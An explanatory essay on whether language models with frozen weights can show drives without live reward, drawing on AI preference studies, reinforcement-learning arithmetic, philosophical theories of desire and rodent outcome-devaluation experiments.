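# Can a language model show drives when nothing is rewarding it during the test?

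## Weights, context and reward in a test of a language model

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, partly by using reward, a number that scores what the model has just produced. Researchers usually test the finished model with training switched off, so no score reaches the network and nothing the model does during the test changes how likely it is to do the same thing next time. They use some of these tests to find out what a model prefers or pursues. Animal researchers have mostly studied motivation alongside reward and learning, so it is an open question whether a drive can appear in a test that involves no learning from reward.

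In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on twenty models. Each session started in a new, empty container (a sealed-off virtual computer) and lasted at most ten turns. The model had a command line, a web search, a tool for fetching web pages and a tool for ending the session. The researchers told it in the prompt that it had some free time and could do whatever it liked. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical pictures such as the Mandelbrot set, while OpenAI's GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Some of the weaker models got confused by the tools and quit early. The models received no reward for anything they did. The researchers ran twenty sessions per model, and each model began the twentieth with the same weights as the first.

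In the same study, models were offered two batches of the same task, the second either twice or half the size of the first, and had to choose one and complete it. Some tasks were tedious (converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically) and others were creative (crossword clues, metaphors). For the same length of output, models chose the smaller batch more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Here too, the models' weights stayed fixed across all trials.

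### Weights, policy and context

The weights are the numbers that define a trained network, and a large model has billions of them. Given some text, they determine a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Inference is running the network to produce text one token at a time, and it does not change the weights. The context is the text the model can read at a given moment, including its instructions, its own earlier output and anything its tools have returned.

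A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the context and the action is the text it produces. *Social Priors* (2026) measures a policy almost directly. It offers a model two tasks, as Wang and colleagues do, and records the probabilities that the first token of the reply is A or B, running every pair in both orders. Wang and colleagues instead sample replies at random from the model's probabilities. Two sessions can then differ even with the same prompt and weights, so a difference between sessions doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

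The process that trains a policy is separate from the policy itself. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates training with a thermostat that earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise. At first it turns the heater on and off at random. Over many attempts, training adjusts it until it follows a sensible rule, such as "heater on below 70, off otherwise". After training stops, the thermostat still follows the rule and heats the room, although it receives no reward and the rule contains no term for reward. If the owner then changes the reward to favor 60 degrees, the thermostat will keep heating to 70 until someone retrains it.

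Many people in machine learning call the trained network an "agent", which suggests that it pursues goals. The term "policy" leaves open whether it does.

### The policy-gradient update

The simplest way for reward to change a policy is the policy-gradient update:

change in weights = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the action

In symbols, Δθ = α (r − b) ∇ log π(a | s), where θ is the weights, s is the situation, a is the action and π(a | s) is the probability the model gives that action in that situation. The gradient, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to make the action just taken more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. The baseline b is a reference level, often the average reward over a batch of attempts. Lambert explains that subtracting it makes the updates less noisy without shifting their average direction.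 The action becomes more likely in future if its reward r is above the baseline and less likely if it is below.

Suppose a policy has a single weight θ and chooses between writing metaphors and sorting words. It chooses metaphors with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. The gradient of the log-probability of choosing metaphors is one minus that probability, so it is also 0.5. Suppose the policy chooses metaphors and the baseline is 50.

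| Learning rate | Reward | Change in θ | Probability of metaphors next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 × 50 × 0.5 = +0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 × (−50) × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 × 50 × 0.5 = 0 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 × (−50) × 0.5 = 0 | 0.50 |

Frozen weights amount to a learning rate of zero. In the lower half of the table it makes no difference whether the reward is 0, 100 or a million. (A reward of exactly 50 would also change nothing at the higher learning rate, because it equals the baseline. A network in the middle of training can therefore stand still for a while too, if its rewards come out just as expected.)

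The number can still affect the model's output if someone shows it to the model. Suppose the toy policy has a second weight, fixed at 0.01, that multiplies any score x printed in the context, so that the probability of metaphors becomes 1/(1 + e^(−(θ + 0.01x))). With the learning rate still at zero, printing "100" leaves θ at 0 but raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, and deleting that line returns it to 0.50. If earlier training had left the second weight at −0.01, the same printed score would have lowered the probability to 0.27. A score in the context is an input like any other, and a frozen network's response to it depends on weights set before the test began.

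Text in the context can carry a good deal from one step to the next. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models three times each, telling them that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. In each run of ten cycles, the model's closing note from one cycle became input to the next, and a store of written memories persisted throughout. In one run, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tested whether it could predict its own behaviour, and wrote that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the human operator. It began by reading its stored notes instead, then recorded the failure and redesigned the experiment to predict broad categories of action. Its weights had not changed. The operator had approved the model's working definition of "emergence" in the same run, which was about the closest thing to a reward, but that approval too could affect the model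 only as text.

### What reward does besides teaching

In the update above, reward serves only to change the weights. Neuroscientists use the word more broadly. Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, separates three functions. Rewards teach, as when a cat in a cage happens to press a lever, gets food and then presses it more and more often. They attract, so an animal approaches food, makes an effort to get it and picks the better of two portions. They also give pleasure, at least in humans, though Schultz considers pleasure very hard to measure in other animals.

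Freezing the weights stops reward from teaching the model through weight changes. Freezing alone does not remove attraction, because a system that picks the better of two options must already value them differently, and earlier training may have produced that difference. Freezing also doesn't show whether the model feels pleasure, and Wang and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences at all.

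Schultz adds that a reward remains a reward when one of its functions goes unused. Food, for example, is still rewarding to an animal that never presses a lever and so never learns from pressing it. *Reward as a facet of word meaning* also cites lesion studies in animals which suggest that brain damage can separately abolish wanting (the motivation to pursue a reward) and liking (the pleasure of getting it). These studies only partly support the case for a drive without live reward, because they separate wanting from liking, and a closer match to a frozen network would be an animal that still wants things after all its learning has stopped.

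### Drive, habit and extinction

A drive is a lasting internal state that pushes a system toward a kind of outcome and changes its behaviour when the value or availability of that outcome changes. A habit is a response that a situation triggers even after the outcome has lost its value. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in human behaviour between goal-directed actions, which typically change when the value of the outcome does, and habits, which form through repetition in stable settings and lack that flexibility. The standard way to tell them apart is outcome devaluation, in which researchers reduce the value of the outcome, for instance by feeding an animal until it is full, and see whether the animal still works for it.

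Language models clearly sometimes respond in ways that have little to do with any outcome. When Wang and colleagues asked models to choose between pieces of professional work, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B favoured whichever option came first by an estimated factor of 257. The researchers estimated this reaction to the prompt's layout separately to keep it out of their preference scores. The aversion to tedium is harder to classify. A network might have a lasting aversion to dull work that would give way if the work became important enough, or it might have learned to answer "the shorter one" whenever a prompt looks like a chore. The 900 trials per model fit either explanation, because none of them changed the value of finishing the work. *Social Priors* comes closer to varying that value by changing who benefits from a task. In one version a user needs the result, and in another no one will ever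 read it.

Acquisition is the formation of a drive through experience, and expression is its appearance in behaviour once formed. Tests with frozen weights can only measure expression. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models to rate their motivation before and after a task, and also records their performance, effort and choices between pairs of tasks. None of these measures shows where a preference came from. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they found do not follow in any obvious way from the aims of training. But they acknowledge that, without access to the base models (the networks before the later rounds of training), they could not test which preferences arise in the initial training on text or which later choices by developers may drive them. Their evidence that models express these preferences is fairly strong, but their description of the preferences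 as "emergent" remains a guess about how they were acquired.

Animal researchers use "extinction" to mean either a test condition in which a response is no longer rewarded or the fading of the response itself. *Food Restriction Level and Reinforcement Schedule Differentially Influence Behavior* uses both senses. In this study, mice that had learned to press a lever for sugar water went through ten-minute "extinction sessions", in which pressing the lever did nothing. The study also measures how much the response fades with an "extinction index", the later response rate divided by the sum of the earlier and later rates. A mouse that keeps pressing at a steady pace scores 0.5, and one that gives up scores close to 0.

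In a test in extinction, the experimenter withholds the outcome so that behaviour reflects only what the subject learned beforehand. The test is short so that it measures the response before it fades. *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* reports such a test with people. Participants first learned to select symbols that brought chocolate milk or orange juice. In the test, either choice brought only an occasional sip of mint tea, so the session gave them no new reason to prefer one symbol over the other.

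A frozen language model that receives no score is in something like a permanent extinction test, though the match is imperfect. A mouse's pressing declines over its ten-minute test because the mouse is still learning, whereas frozen weights cannot lose a response however long the test runs. The forced-choice experiments also arguably withhold nothing. Wang and colleagues treat the chosen task as the stake, and in most of their trials the model goes on to complete it. If doing the task is the outcome, the model does receive the outcome in those trials and lacks only a training signal.

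### Ways to restore a live reward channel

A live reward channel is any route by which reward received during a test can change what the system does later. Researchers have three ways to open one:

- They can put past actions and their rewards into the context and leave the weights frozen. Improvement that comes about this way is in-context reinforcement learning, and *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) likens learning from the context to the update worked through above.
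- They can update some of the weights on material the model meets while in use, which is test-time training. It carries reward only if reward enters into the update.
- They can run further rounds of weight training after the main training has ended, which is continual fine-tuning.

How much a test of motivation needs live reward or changing weights depends on how one defines motivation, and there are four main views. On the first, only systems that can still learn from reward have motivation, so a frozen network at most replays the results of past training. On the second, motivation shows in what a system does without reward or new learning, so frozen weights are no obstacle. On the third, a frozen model can still have live reward, because it can read its past actions and their rewards in the context and act differently as a result. On the fourth, a frozen network may express a drive, but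 researchers can study how drives form, strengthen and disappear only where the weights change.

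## The view that motivation needs a system that reward can still teach

On the most widely held theory of desire, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes alongside its rivals, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined Radioman, who is disposed to turn on every radio he comes across but takes no pleasure in this and can give no reason for it. The theory implies that he wants the radios on, which sounds wrong. A more careful version defines desire as a disposition to do whatever one believes will bring something about, but this also counts too much as desire. A nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will end in a double fault may end up serving that way without wanting the fault.

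*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) uses the case of Radioman to introduce theories that define desire by learning from reward. The case is relevant to frozen networks because Radioman has a stable disposition, and a test with fixed weights also reveals one, which leaves open what more a desire would require.

If the right dispositions were enough for desire, a language model could acquire a desire from a line of text. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss a simulated town whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. One inhabitant's written description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and the character invited every resident and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such a character has desires according to theories based on dispositions, although no reward had reinforced that particular goal. Anyone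 who thinks a line of text shouldn't be enough to create a desire has a reason to require learning as well.

### History, capacity and learning under way

The claim that motivation needs learning can mean that a drive must have a history of learning behind it. It can mean that the system must have a standing capacity to learn from reward, whether or not it is using that capacity. Or it can mean that reward must be changing the system at the very time it shows the drive. These come apart in ordinary cases:

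| Case | History of learning | Capacity to learn | Learning now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory-set thermostat | No | No | No |
| Newborn's hunger before the first feed | No | Yes | No |
| Sleeping adult's desire for coffee | Yes | Yes | No |
| Network halfway through training with reward | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same network with its weights frozen | Yes | No, unless learning in the context counts | No |

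The philosopher Fred Dretske's theory requires a history of learning, as does Patrick Butlin's amended version of it. Tim Räz also requires one, and adds something close to a standing capacity to learn from reward. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder define desire by such a capacity, and Pober keeps their approach but changes which part of the reward system matters. None of them requires learning to be under way, although people who dismiss motivation in frozen models often seem to have that requirement in mind.

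### Dretske's bird and Butlin's amendment

Dretske held that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning is what puts thought in charge. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives his conditions as follows:

1. The system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment.
2. The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in such a state.
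3. It learns this partly because the state correlates with that feature.

A bird pecks at things as it explores, and its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in view. The pellets taste good, so the bird gradually forms a connection between that state and pecking. The third condition matters most. The connection formed because the state occurred when red pellets were present, so what the state indicates helps explain why the bird now pecks. For Dretske, the state has come to represent red pellets, and the bird eats them because it "thinks" they are there.

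These conditions don't require the bird to keep learning. If it lost the ability to learn, its pecking would still have the same explanation. A frozen network can also satisfy the conditions, provided that training linked its internal states to its outputs because of what those states correlated with. Dretske would have resisted this conclusion. In 1993 he wrote that genuine artificial intelligence was impossible, because nothing artificial could be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske's 1988 book mentions learning in artificial neural networks.

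Butlin objects that the conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories by comparing its answers with the correct labels. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pandas, and training preserved the weights that turn this pattern into the answer "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets the conditions, although it pursues no goal. Butlin adds the condition that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. It must use information about how outputs change later inputs, and it must work to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction.

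Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, has this sensitivity. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s, and corrects it using the error

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is a discount on later reward and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation. Suppose an agent must open a door, which earns nothing, to reach a button that earns 10. Let γ be 0.9, let both estimates start at 0, and let each correction move an estimate by half the error. On the first run only the button's estimate changes, from 0 to 5. On the second run the error for the door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the door's estimate rises to 2.25, though opening it has still never earned anything. After enough runs the estimates settle at 9 for the door and 10 for the button. The agent opens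 the door because of what comes afterwards. AlexNet could not learn anything of the kind, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

By this standard, a language model that has only learned to predict the next word is not an agent, because its outputs never affect its inputs during that training. Butlin says a system cannot produce words for the sake of later words unless its training let outputs shape later inputs and it has some way to evaluate whole sequences. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where a command the model types changes what the computer shows next, appears to meet both conditions.

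Butlin also discusses freezing, since engineers often stop training a system once it performs well enough. Butlin prefers to start from actions, which are outputs with the right kind of causal history. On that account, a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning explains more of what it does, and it remains one after learning stops. Butlin also sees some attraction in defining agents by their capacity to learn, but under that definition an untrained system that acts at random would be an agent, and it would cease to be one when its engineers froze it at the height of its skill. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) further argues that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may act for reasons. Searching ahead does not require any change in the weights.

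Because Butlin's account relies on a system's training history, behaviour alone can't show whether the system has goals. Suppose someone uses supervised learning to train a second network to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. The two behave identically, but Butlin counts only the original as an agent. This is a practical problem, because developers do train smaller language models on the outputs of larger ones. A researcher with two frozen models that give the same answers would need their training records to know which of them has goals in Butlin's sense. Butlin also says that this notion of a goal is not meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, so a frozen network could have goals in that sense and still have only habits in the sense that outcome devaluation tests.

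### Räz on control

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) also concludes that an agent needs a certain kind of history, but starts from the idea of control. An agent must control what it does, which means the mechanism behind its behaviour must be its own, and Räz argues that a system comes to own such a mechanism by learning.

The argument uses a small program that plays a game of attack and defence. An attacker shows an arrow and then moves left or right, and the program has to move the same way to block it. At first the program picks a direction at random, but each successful block strengthens the connection between the arrow and the move. In the first rounds, the designers' choices and a random number explain everything the program does. After many rounds, its probabilities reflect what has happened to it, and Räz treats these probabilities as very simple reasons of its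 own. A second program, with the right answers built in, plays perfectly from the start but controls nothing, because its designers made every decision for it.

After 250 rounds the arrows reverse their meaning. The success rate of one version of the learning program drops from over 90% to under 10%, then climbs back. The program with built-in answers drops to zero and stays there. Räz then considers an improved version with a built-in rule to keep a response that earns a reward and switch if it doesn't. This version copes with the reversal, and its behaviour depends on past rewards. Räz still denies that it is an agent, because its designers fixed the rule, and adds the requirement that the mechanism producing the behaviour must itself be able to change through contact with the environment.

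If someone froze the learning program at round 249, it would keep the control it had acquired but fail this added requirement. A frozen language model that reads about its past rewards and changes its answers is harder to classify. Like the improved program, it follows a fixed rule that takes history into account, but training, not a designer, produced that rule. Räz objects to the improved program both because its rule cannot change and because its designers chose it. The second objection seems more important, since Räz's argument is about whom the control belongs to. That objection applies less strongly to the language model.

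### Desire as what drives reward learning

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory is the strongest challenge to the idea that a frozen network can want anything. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, lists three candidates for the essence of desire: it leads to action, it brings pleasure when satisfied, or it opens us to reward-based learning. Arpaly and Schroeder choose learning. Their 2014 book argues that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, and that a reward is whatever triggers a particular kind of learning.

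Their method resembles the way chemists found out what water is. They begin with the familiar effects of desire, look for the cause of those effects in the brain, and identify desire with that cause. In mammals they find a system that releases dopamine. It compares the reward an animal expected with the reward it received and sends a learning signal when the two differ. Pober repeats their example of Juan, a beginner at dancing who steps back as his partner steps forward. She smiles, his brain releases a positive learning signal, and he becomes more likely to repeat the step. Juan therefore desires the smile, or something it stands for, such as her approval.

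On this account, Radioman has no desire to turn on radios, because he learns nothing from them. Pober notes in passing that one could imagine a modified Radioman whose reward system responded to the radios, with everything else unchanged. That man would be a harder case for the theory.

In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan argues that desire should be explained by learning rather than by action or pleasure, and applies this view to computers. Tan cites a study in which heroin addicts in hospital pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for a dose of morphine too small to give them any pleasure. Tan also uses Galen Strawson's thought experiment about creatures that cannot move but hope for sunshine and dread storms. The addicts show that people can work for something they don't enjoy, but pressing a lever is an action, so the study doesn't favour learning over action. The immobile creatures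 count against the action-based theory, but their hopes and fears fit a theory based on pleasure at least as well as one based on learning.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many critics also find it hard to accept that, if learning is all that desire requires, a creature could desire sunny days without feeling better when the sun came out or doing anything to bring sunshine about. Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that scientific definitions often leave out the features by which people first recognised a thing. Still, their theory avoids the odd conclusion that Radioman has desires by accepting the odd conclusion that this creature does.

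The system that produces a person's learning signal is part of the person, but a language model's trainer is separate from the network and is disconnected when the weights are frozen. Nothing the network represents can then contribute to a learning signal, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory the model desires nothing, however persistently it avoids dull tasks.

One reply is that the network would produce such a signal again if someone reconnected it to its trainer. But whoever reconnects it also decides what to reward. If the owner of Lambert's thermostat restarted training with a reward for 60 degrees, the theory would imply that the thermostat already desired 60 while it was still heating the room to 70. A better reply is that the model can learn from rewards it reads about in its context. The theory allows this, since Tan stresses that the learning signal need not be dopamine or have any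 particular physical form. That doesn't settle whether reading about a reward is enough like being taught by one.

### Expected reward and a frozen estimate

Arpaly and Schroeder identify desire with the part of the reward system that registers reward on receipt. Pober thinks it should be identified with the part that predicts reward beforehand. Two invented cases show the difference. Marge finds the thought of frog legs disgusting, tries them to be polite and loves them. Homer adored a certain chocolate bar as a child, buys one years later with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. On Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, Marge had desired frog legs all along and Homer did not desire the chocolate when he bought it. It is more natural to say that Homer wanted the chocolate and that Marge's desire began with her first bite, though Arpaly and Schroeder can reply that Marge had desired some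 more general taste and didn't know that frog legs had it.

Pober's main argument is about timing and doesn't depend on these intuitions. Desires move people to get things, so they have to operate before the thing arrives. A response to receiving the reward comes too late to do that. In a 1992 experiment by Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned to press the left of two levers for apple juice when a light blinked. Early on, their dopamine neurons fired when the juice came. Once the monkeys knew the task, the neurons fired at the light instead. By then the light led the monkeys to expect juice, so its arrival no longer surprised them.

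In Pober's revised theory, desiring something means expecting, through the reward system, that it will be rewarding. The lasting desire is the system's readiness to produce a learning signal in response to cues for that thing. Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option and rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober replies that a desire for sun tomorrow and a belief that there will be sun tomorrow can have the same content and differ in how a person should respond to them. If the morning is grey, the person should give up the belief, but the desire gives them a reason to change the weather if they could.

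Suppose the agent with the door and the button is frozen once its estimates have reached 9 and 10. It still opens the door, because it still chooses the action with the highest estimate. If its engineers then disconnect the button, each press produces an error of 0 − 10 = −10. A learning agent would cut its estimate for the button to 5 after one press and soon give up. The frozen agent keeps the estimate at 10 and presses for as long as they let it run. It is like Homer if he could never find out that the chocolate was too sweet, and Pober holds that Homer wanted the chocolate.

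The frozen estimate therefore seems to satisfy the part of the definition about expectation, but it fits the part about the learning signal less well. The agent can still calculate an error but no longer learns from it, and Pober keeps the technical sense of reward as something that triggers learning. How much this matters depends on which part of the theory one finds convincing. The argument from timing is stronger, and it requires only an expectation that comes before the outcome and moves the agent to act, which a frozen network can have. Someone who accepts the revision for this reason has already weakened the link between desire and learning that made the theory attractive.

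Most language models also have no separate estimate of future reward when in use. Many training methods never create one, and those that do normally discard it when training ends. To meet even the easier half of Pober's definition, a deployed model would need such an estimate somewhere in the network that produces its words, and researchers would have to find it.

### Evolution, design and sleep

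Daniel Dennett asked why the link between a state and a behaviour has to come from learning, when evolution or a designer could set up the same link. Butlin's quick answer is that without a learning requirement, thermostats would count as agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin admits that this answer is not satisfying. A fuller one is that agents need some independence from the information that went into making them. Butlin then accepts Dretske's learning requirement without claiming to have proved it. Räz also argues on practical grounds that a designer who wanted to build in the best route to every possible target on a square grid of side n would have to store n² − 1 routes, and far more once walls can appear anywhere. That explains why engineers use learning, but it doesn't show that a system with a large enough table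 would lack motivation.

Hunger in a newborn is the best case for Dennett's side, because evolution supplied it and it still looks like a drive. Räz accepts that people are not yet agents at birth, which is consistent, but it is hard to believe that a newborn's hunger is not a drive. The reward theory handles the case more easily, since a baby's reward system can respond to milk from the start. But if evolution can supply a drive, it is hard to explain why supervised copying could not, and Butlin's distinction between a reinforcement learner and a system that copies it starts to look arbitrary.

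Kiefer (2025), in *On the possibility of deep alignment*, argues that only living things have motivation of their own. On this view, their actions arise from physical fluctuations in their bodies, while digital computers suppress such fluctuations in order to run a program. If that is right, it doesn't matter whether a model's weights are frozen, because a network in the middle of training has no motivation of its own either.

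The standard problem for the claim that a desire requires learning to be happening at that moment is that people still want their children to do well while asleep or under anaesthetic. Some philosophers answer that only active desires are real and that a sleeper has a disposition to form them. But lasting desires also explain things in waking life. Someone might notice a new tin of tea on a kitchen counter because she already wanted to try new teas, even though she wasn't thinking about tea. Arpaly and Schroeder accept lasting desires, and Pober compares them to a light bulb, which is still there when the light is off.

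The comparison with a sleeper only weakly supports attributing drives to a frozen network, because the sleeper can wake up and learn and the network can't. The sleeper also has both a history of learning and an intact capacity for it, so the example can't show which of them the desire depends on. A better test would be a person who had permanently lost the ability to learn from reward but still got up and made the coffee they had always liked. Arpaly and Schroeder would have to say that this person no longer wants coffee. Most people would probably say that the person does, and anyone who agrees has little reason to deny that a network has a drive merely because its weights are frozen.

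## The view that motivation shows in behaviour without reward or new learning

Animal researchers rarely get to study a subject that still wants things but can no longer learn. The closest they usually come is a test in extinction, in which the subject gets no reward. Their reasoning suggests that a drive shows in how a subject uses what it has already learned. If so, a test without reward is a good way to look for a drive.

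The researchers who developed these tests were not writing about language models, so applying the view to frozen networks extends their reasoning. Butlin, whose account of agency requires a history of learning, has argued for a similar view.

### Two levers and two foods

Outcome devaluation can show whether a hungry rat presses a lever to get food or merely out of habit. A change in the worth of the food should affect the pressing directly only if the rat knows that pressing brings that food and can judge the food by its present needs, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). Fresno, Parkes and colleagues (2019), in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*, ran such a test with rats in four steps:

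1. **Training.** Each rat learned that one lever brought grain pellets and the other brought sucrose pellets. Over ten daily sessions, the chance that a press paid off fell from 1 to 0.05.
2. **Devaluation.** The next day, the rat spent an hour in a different cage with 15 grams of one of the two foods, so that it grew tired of that food.
3. **Test.** The rat went straight back to the levers for ten minutes. It could press either one, but neither delivered anything.
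4. **Check.** The rat then had ten minutes with 10 grams of each food, which showed whether it really had come to prefer the one it hadn't just eaten.

The test uses a second food because a full rat may press less for anything. General fullness and tiredness affect pressing on both levers, so they can't explain why a rat prefers one of them. Each rat also took the test again after filling up on the other food, which rules out a liking for sucrose or for the left-hand lever as the explanation.

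Fresno and colleagues were studying connections between brain areas and had damaged some of these areas in every rat. They excluded 15 of the 48 rats because the damage was too small or in the wrong place. In the first test, the remaining 33 rats pressed more, on average, for the food they had not just eaten. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 experiments. Nothing during the ten-minute test gave the rats a reason to favour either lever, so the preference came from what they already knew about the levers and how much they now wanted each food.

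The researchers then swapped the foods between the levers, trained the rats for five more sessions and repeated the test. In ten of the rats, surgery had disconnected the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, from the submedius nucleus, a small region deeper down. These ten now pressed both levers about equally, while nine comparison rats with similar damage but a working connection still chose according to the value of the food. Yet when the ten had both foods in front of them, they ate far more of the one they hadn't filled up on. They still wanted one food more than the other but couldn't use that preference to choose a lever. A subject can therefore fail a devaluation test because it has lost track of which action brings which outcome, even though it still has the drive.

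### Why the food has to stay away

Suppose the researchers had left the food dispensers on during the test. A rat that pressed purely out of habit would start by pressing both levers. Each successful press on the grain lever would bring a pellet it was tired of, so it would learn to press that lever less. After a few minutes it would behave just like a rat that had known from the start which lever to avoid.

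In *Stimulus control of habits*, researchers made some rats ill with lithium chloride so that they came to avoid sucrose pellets, and gave other rats a harmless salt solution. In a test without food, both groups pressed the lever about equally, so the aversion was not affecting their behaviour. When pressing brought pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. Anyone who had run only the second test would have wrongly concluded that the rats were pursuing a goal all along.

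Freezing a network's weights is a more thorough version of the same precaution, provided each trial starts with a fresh context. Otherwise, the model could read the results of its earlier choices and learn from them during the test.

### Habits in mice and people

Animals with a lot of practice often fail the test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) trained 27 mice to press a lever for chocolate or vanilla Ensure, a nutritional drink. A metal ring held each mouse's head still, so that later studies could follow the same brain cells over many days. After the same early training, the mice moved to a schedule on which a press delivered the drink only after a varying wait of about 30 seconds. One group practised for two days and the other for seven.

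Each mouse could drink as much as it liked of the flavour it had been working for on one test day, and of the other flavour on another. Each time, it then had ten minutes with the lever but got no drink for pressing it. Mice with two days of practice pressed much less after filling up on their own flavour (p < 0.0001), while mice with seven days showed no detectable difference (p = 0.63). The researchers also divided each mouse's presses after its own flavour by its total presses over both days. A mouse that pressed 20 times after its own flavour and 60 times after the other would score 0.25, and one that pressed equally after both would score 0.5. The test separated a drive from a habit even though neither group was rewarded during it.

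In a second experiment, with 39 mice, Manusky and colleagues used a drug to quiet the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region that supports habits. The drug quieted the region only in mice whose cells they had made sensitive to it. Among the mice with seven days of practice, those with the quieted region once again pressed less for the devalued flavour (p = 0.0145), and those without the sensitive cells did not (p = 0.255). The mice received the drug about half an hour before the test, so they had no time to relearn the drink's value. Long practice had apparently changed what controlled the lever pressing without removing the goal.

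De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through extra practice, and failed every time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press foot pedals to avoid unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists. A square on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side. Some students had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, in full view of the student, and showed the signals nine more times without giving any shocks. If extra practice had created a habit, the students who had 33 trials should have pressed for the disconnected side more often than those who had two, but they didn't. Another experiment used a loud noise instead of shocks, and in two others the researchers tried to repeat the only published study that had found that extra practice produces habits in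 people.

These failures make it risky to infer a habit from the amount of training, so a language model's enormous amount of training doesn't by itself show that its preferences are habits. People can fail a devaluation test either because their habits are unusually strong or because goals have little influence on their behaviour, and De Wit and colleagues add that the second may explain why people with compulsive disorders fail.

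### A lever that predicted salt

When an animal is fed until it is full, earlier learning might still explain the result. Dayan and Berridge point out in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* (2014) that rats have been full before, and may have learned at the end of earlier meals that food is less pleasant when they are full. Robinson and Berridge avoided this problem in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (2013) by putting rats into a bodily state they had never experienced.

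The researchers fitted 12 female rats with a thin tube into the mouth. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall, with its own sound, the tube delivered a squirt of water three times as salty as seawater. They used a tube because rats will not usually drink anything that salty. A second lever, on the opposite wall, was followed by a squirt of sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats could not trigger or prevent the squirts. After at least 50 pairings, they approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes staying pressed against the far wall.

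One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of severe sodium deficiency. The rats had never been short of salt before, because laboratory rats eat plenty of it. The next day the rats saw the levers again, without any salt or sugar. The researchers used slow-motion video to count approaches, sniffs and nibbles, and subtracted acts of avoidance. They also counted the tongue movements and paw licks that rats make when they like a taste, and the gapes and head shakes they make when a taste disgusts them.

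The rats went to the salt lever the first time it appeared, and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day, although pressing it had never brought them anything. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever. Over 80% of the rats also made some of the movements rats make when something tastes pleasant, before they had tasted any salt in their new state.

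The researchers did not squirt salt water into the rats' mouths again until later that day. Signs of liking were 40 times as frequent as on any previous day, and signs of disgust fell by more than half. Overnight, the rats drank 20.67 millilitres of a milder salt solution, compared with 2.67 in their normal state. Five days later, once their sodium was back to normal, they were much less attracted to the salt lever.

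Robinson and Berridge used another 21 rats to look for Fos, a protein that builds up in recently active brain cells. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, sodium-depleted rats that saw the salt lever had 1,700% more Fos than rats in a normal state. Depletion without the lever produced smaller increases in fewer regions. The rats were split across four conditions, so the percentages are rough, but the pattern suggests that the strongest response needed both the bodily state and the cue. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a similar reversal with the taste itself. Salt lowered the activity of dopamine neurons below its usual level in rats that had enough sodium, but produced larger peaks than sugar did in rats that lacked it.

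The rats had learned only bad things about the salt lever. If they had stored only a score for what followed its appearance, the score would have been negative and they would have kept away. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the rats must also have stored the salty taste the lever predicted, separately from how unpleasant that taste had been. Their new bodily state could then give the taste a new value.

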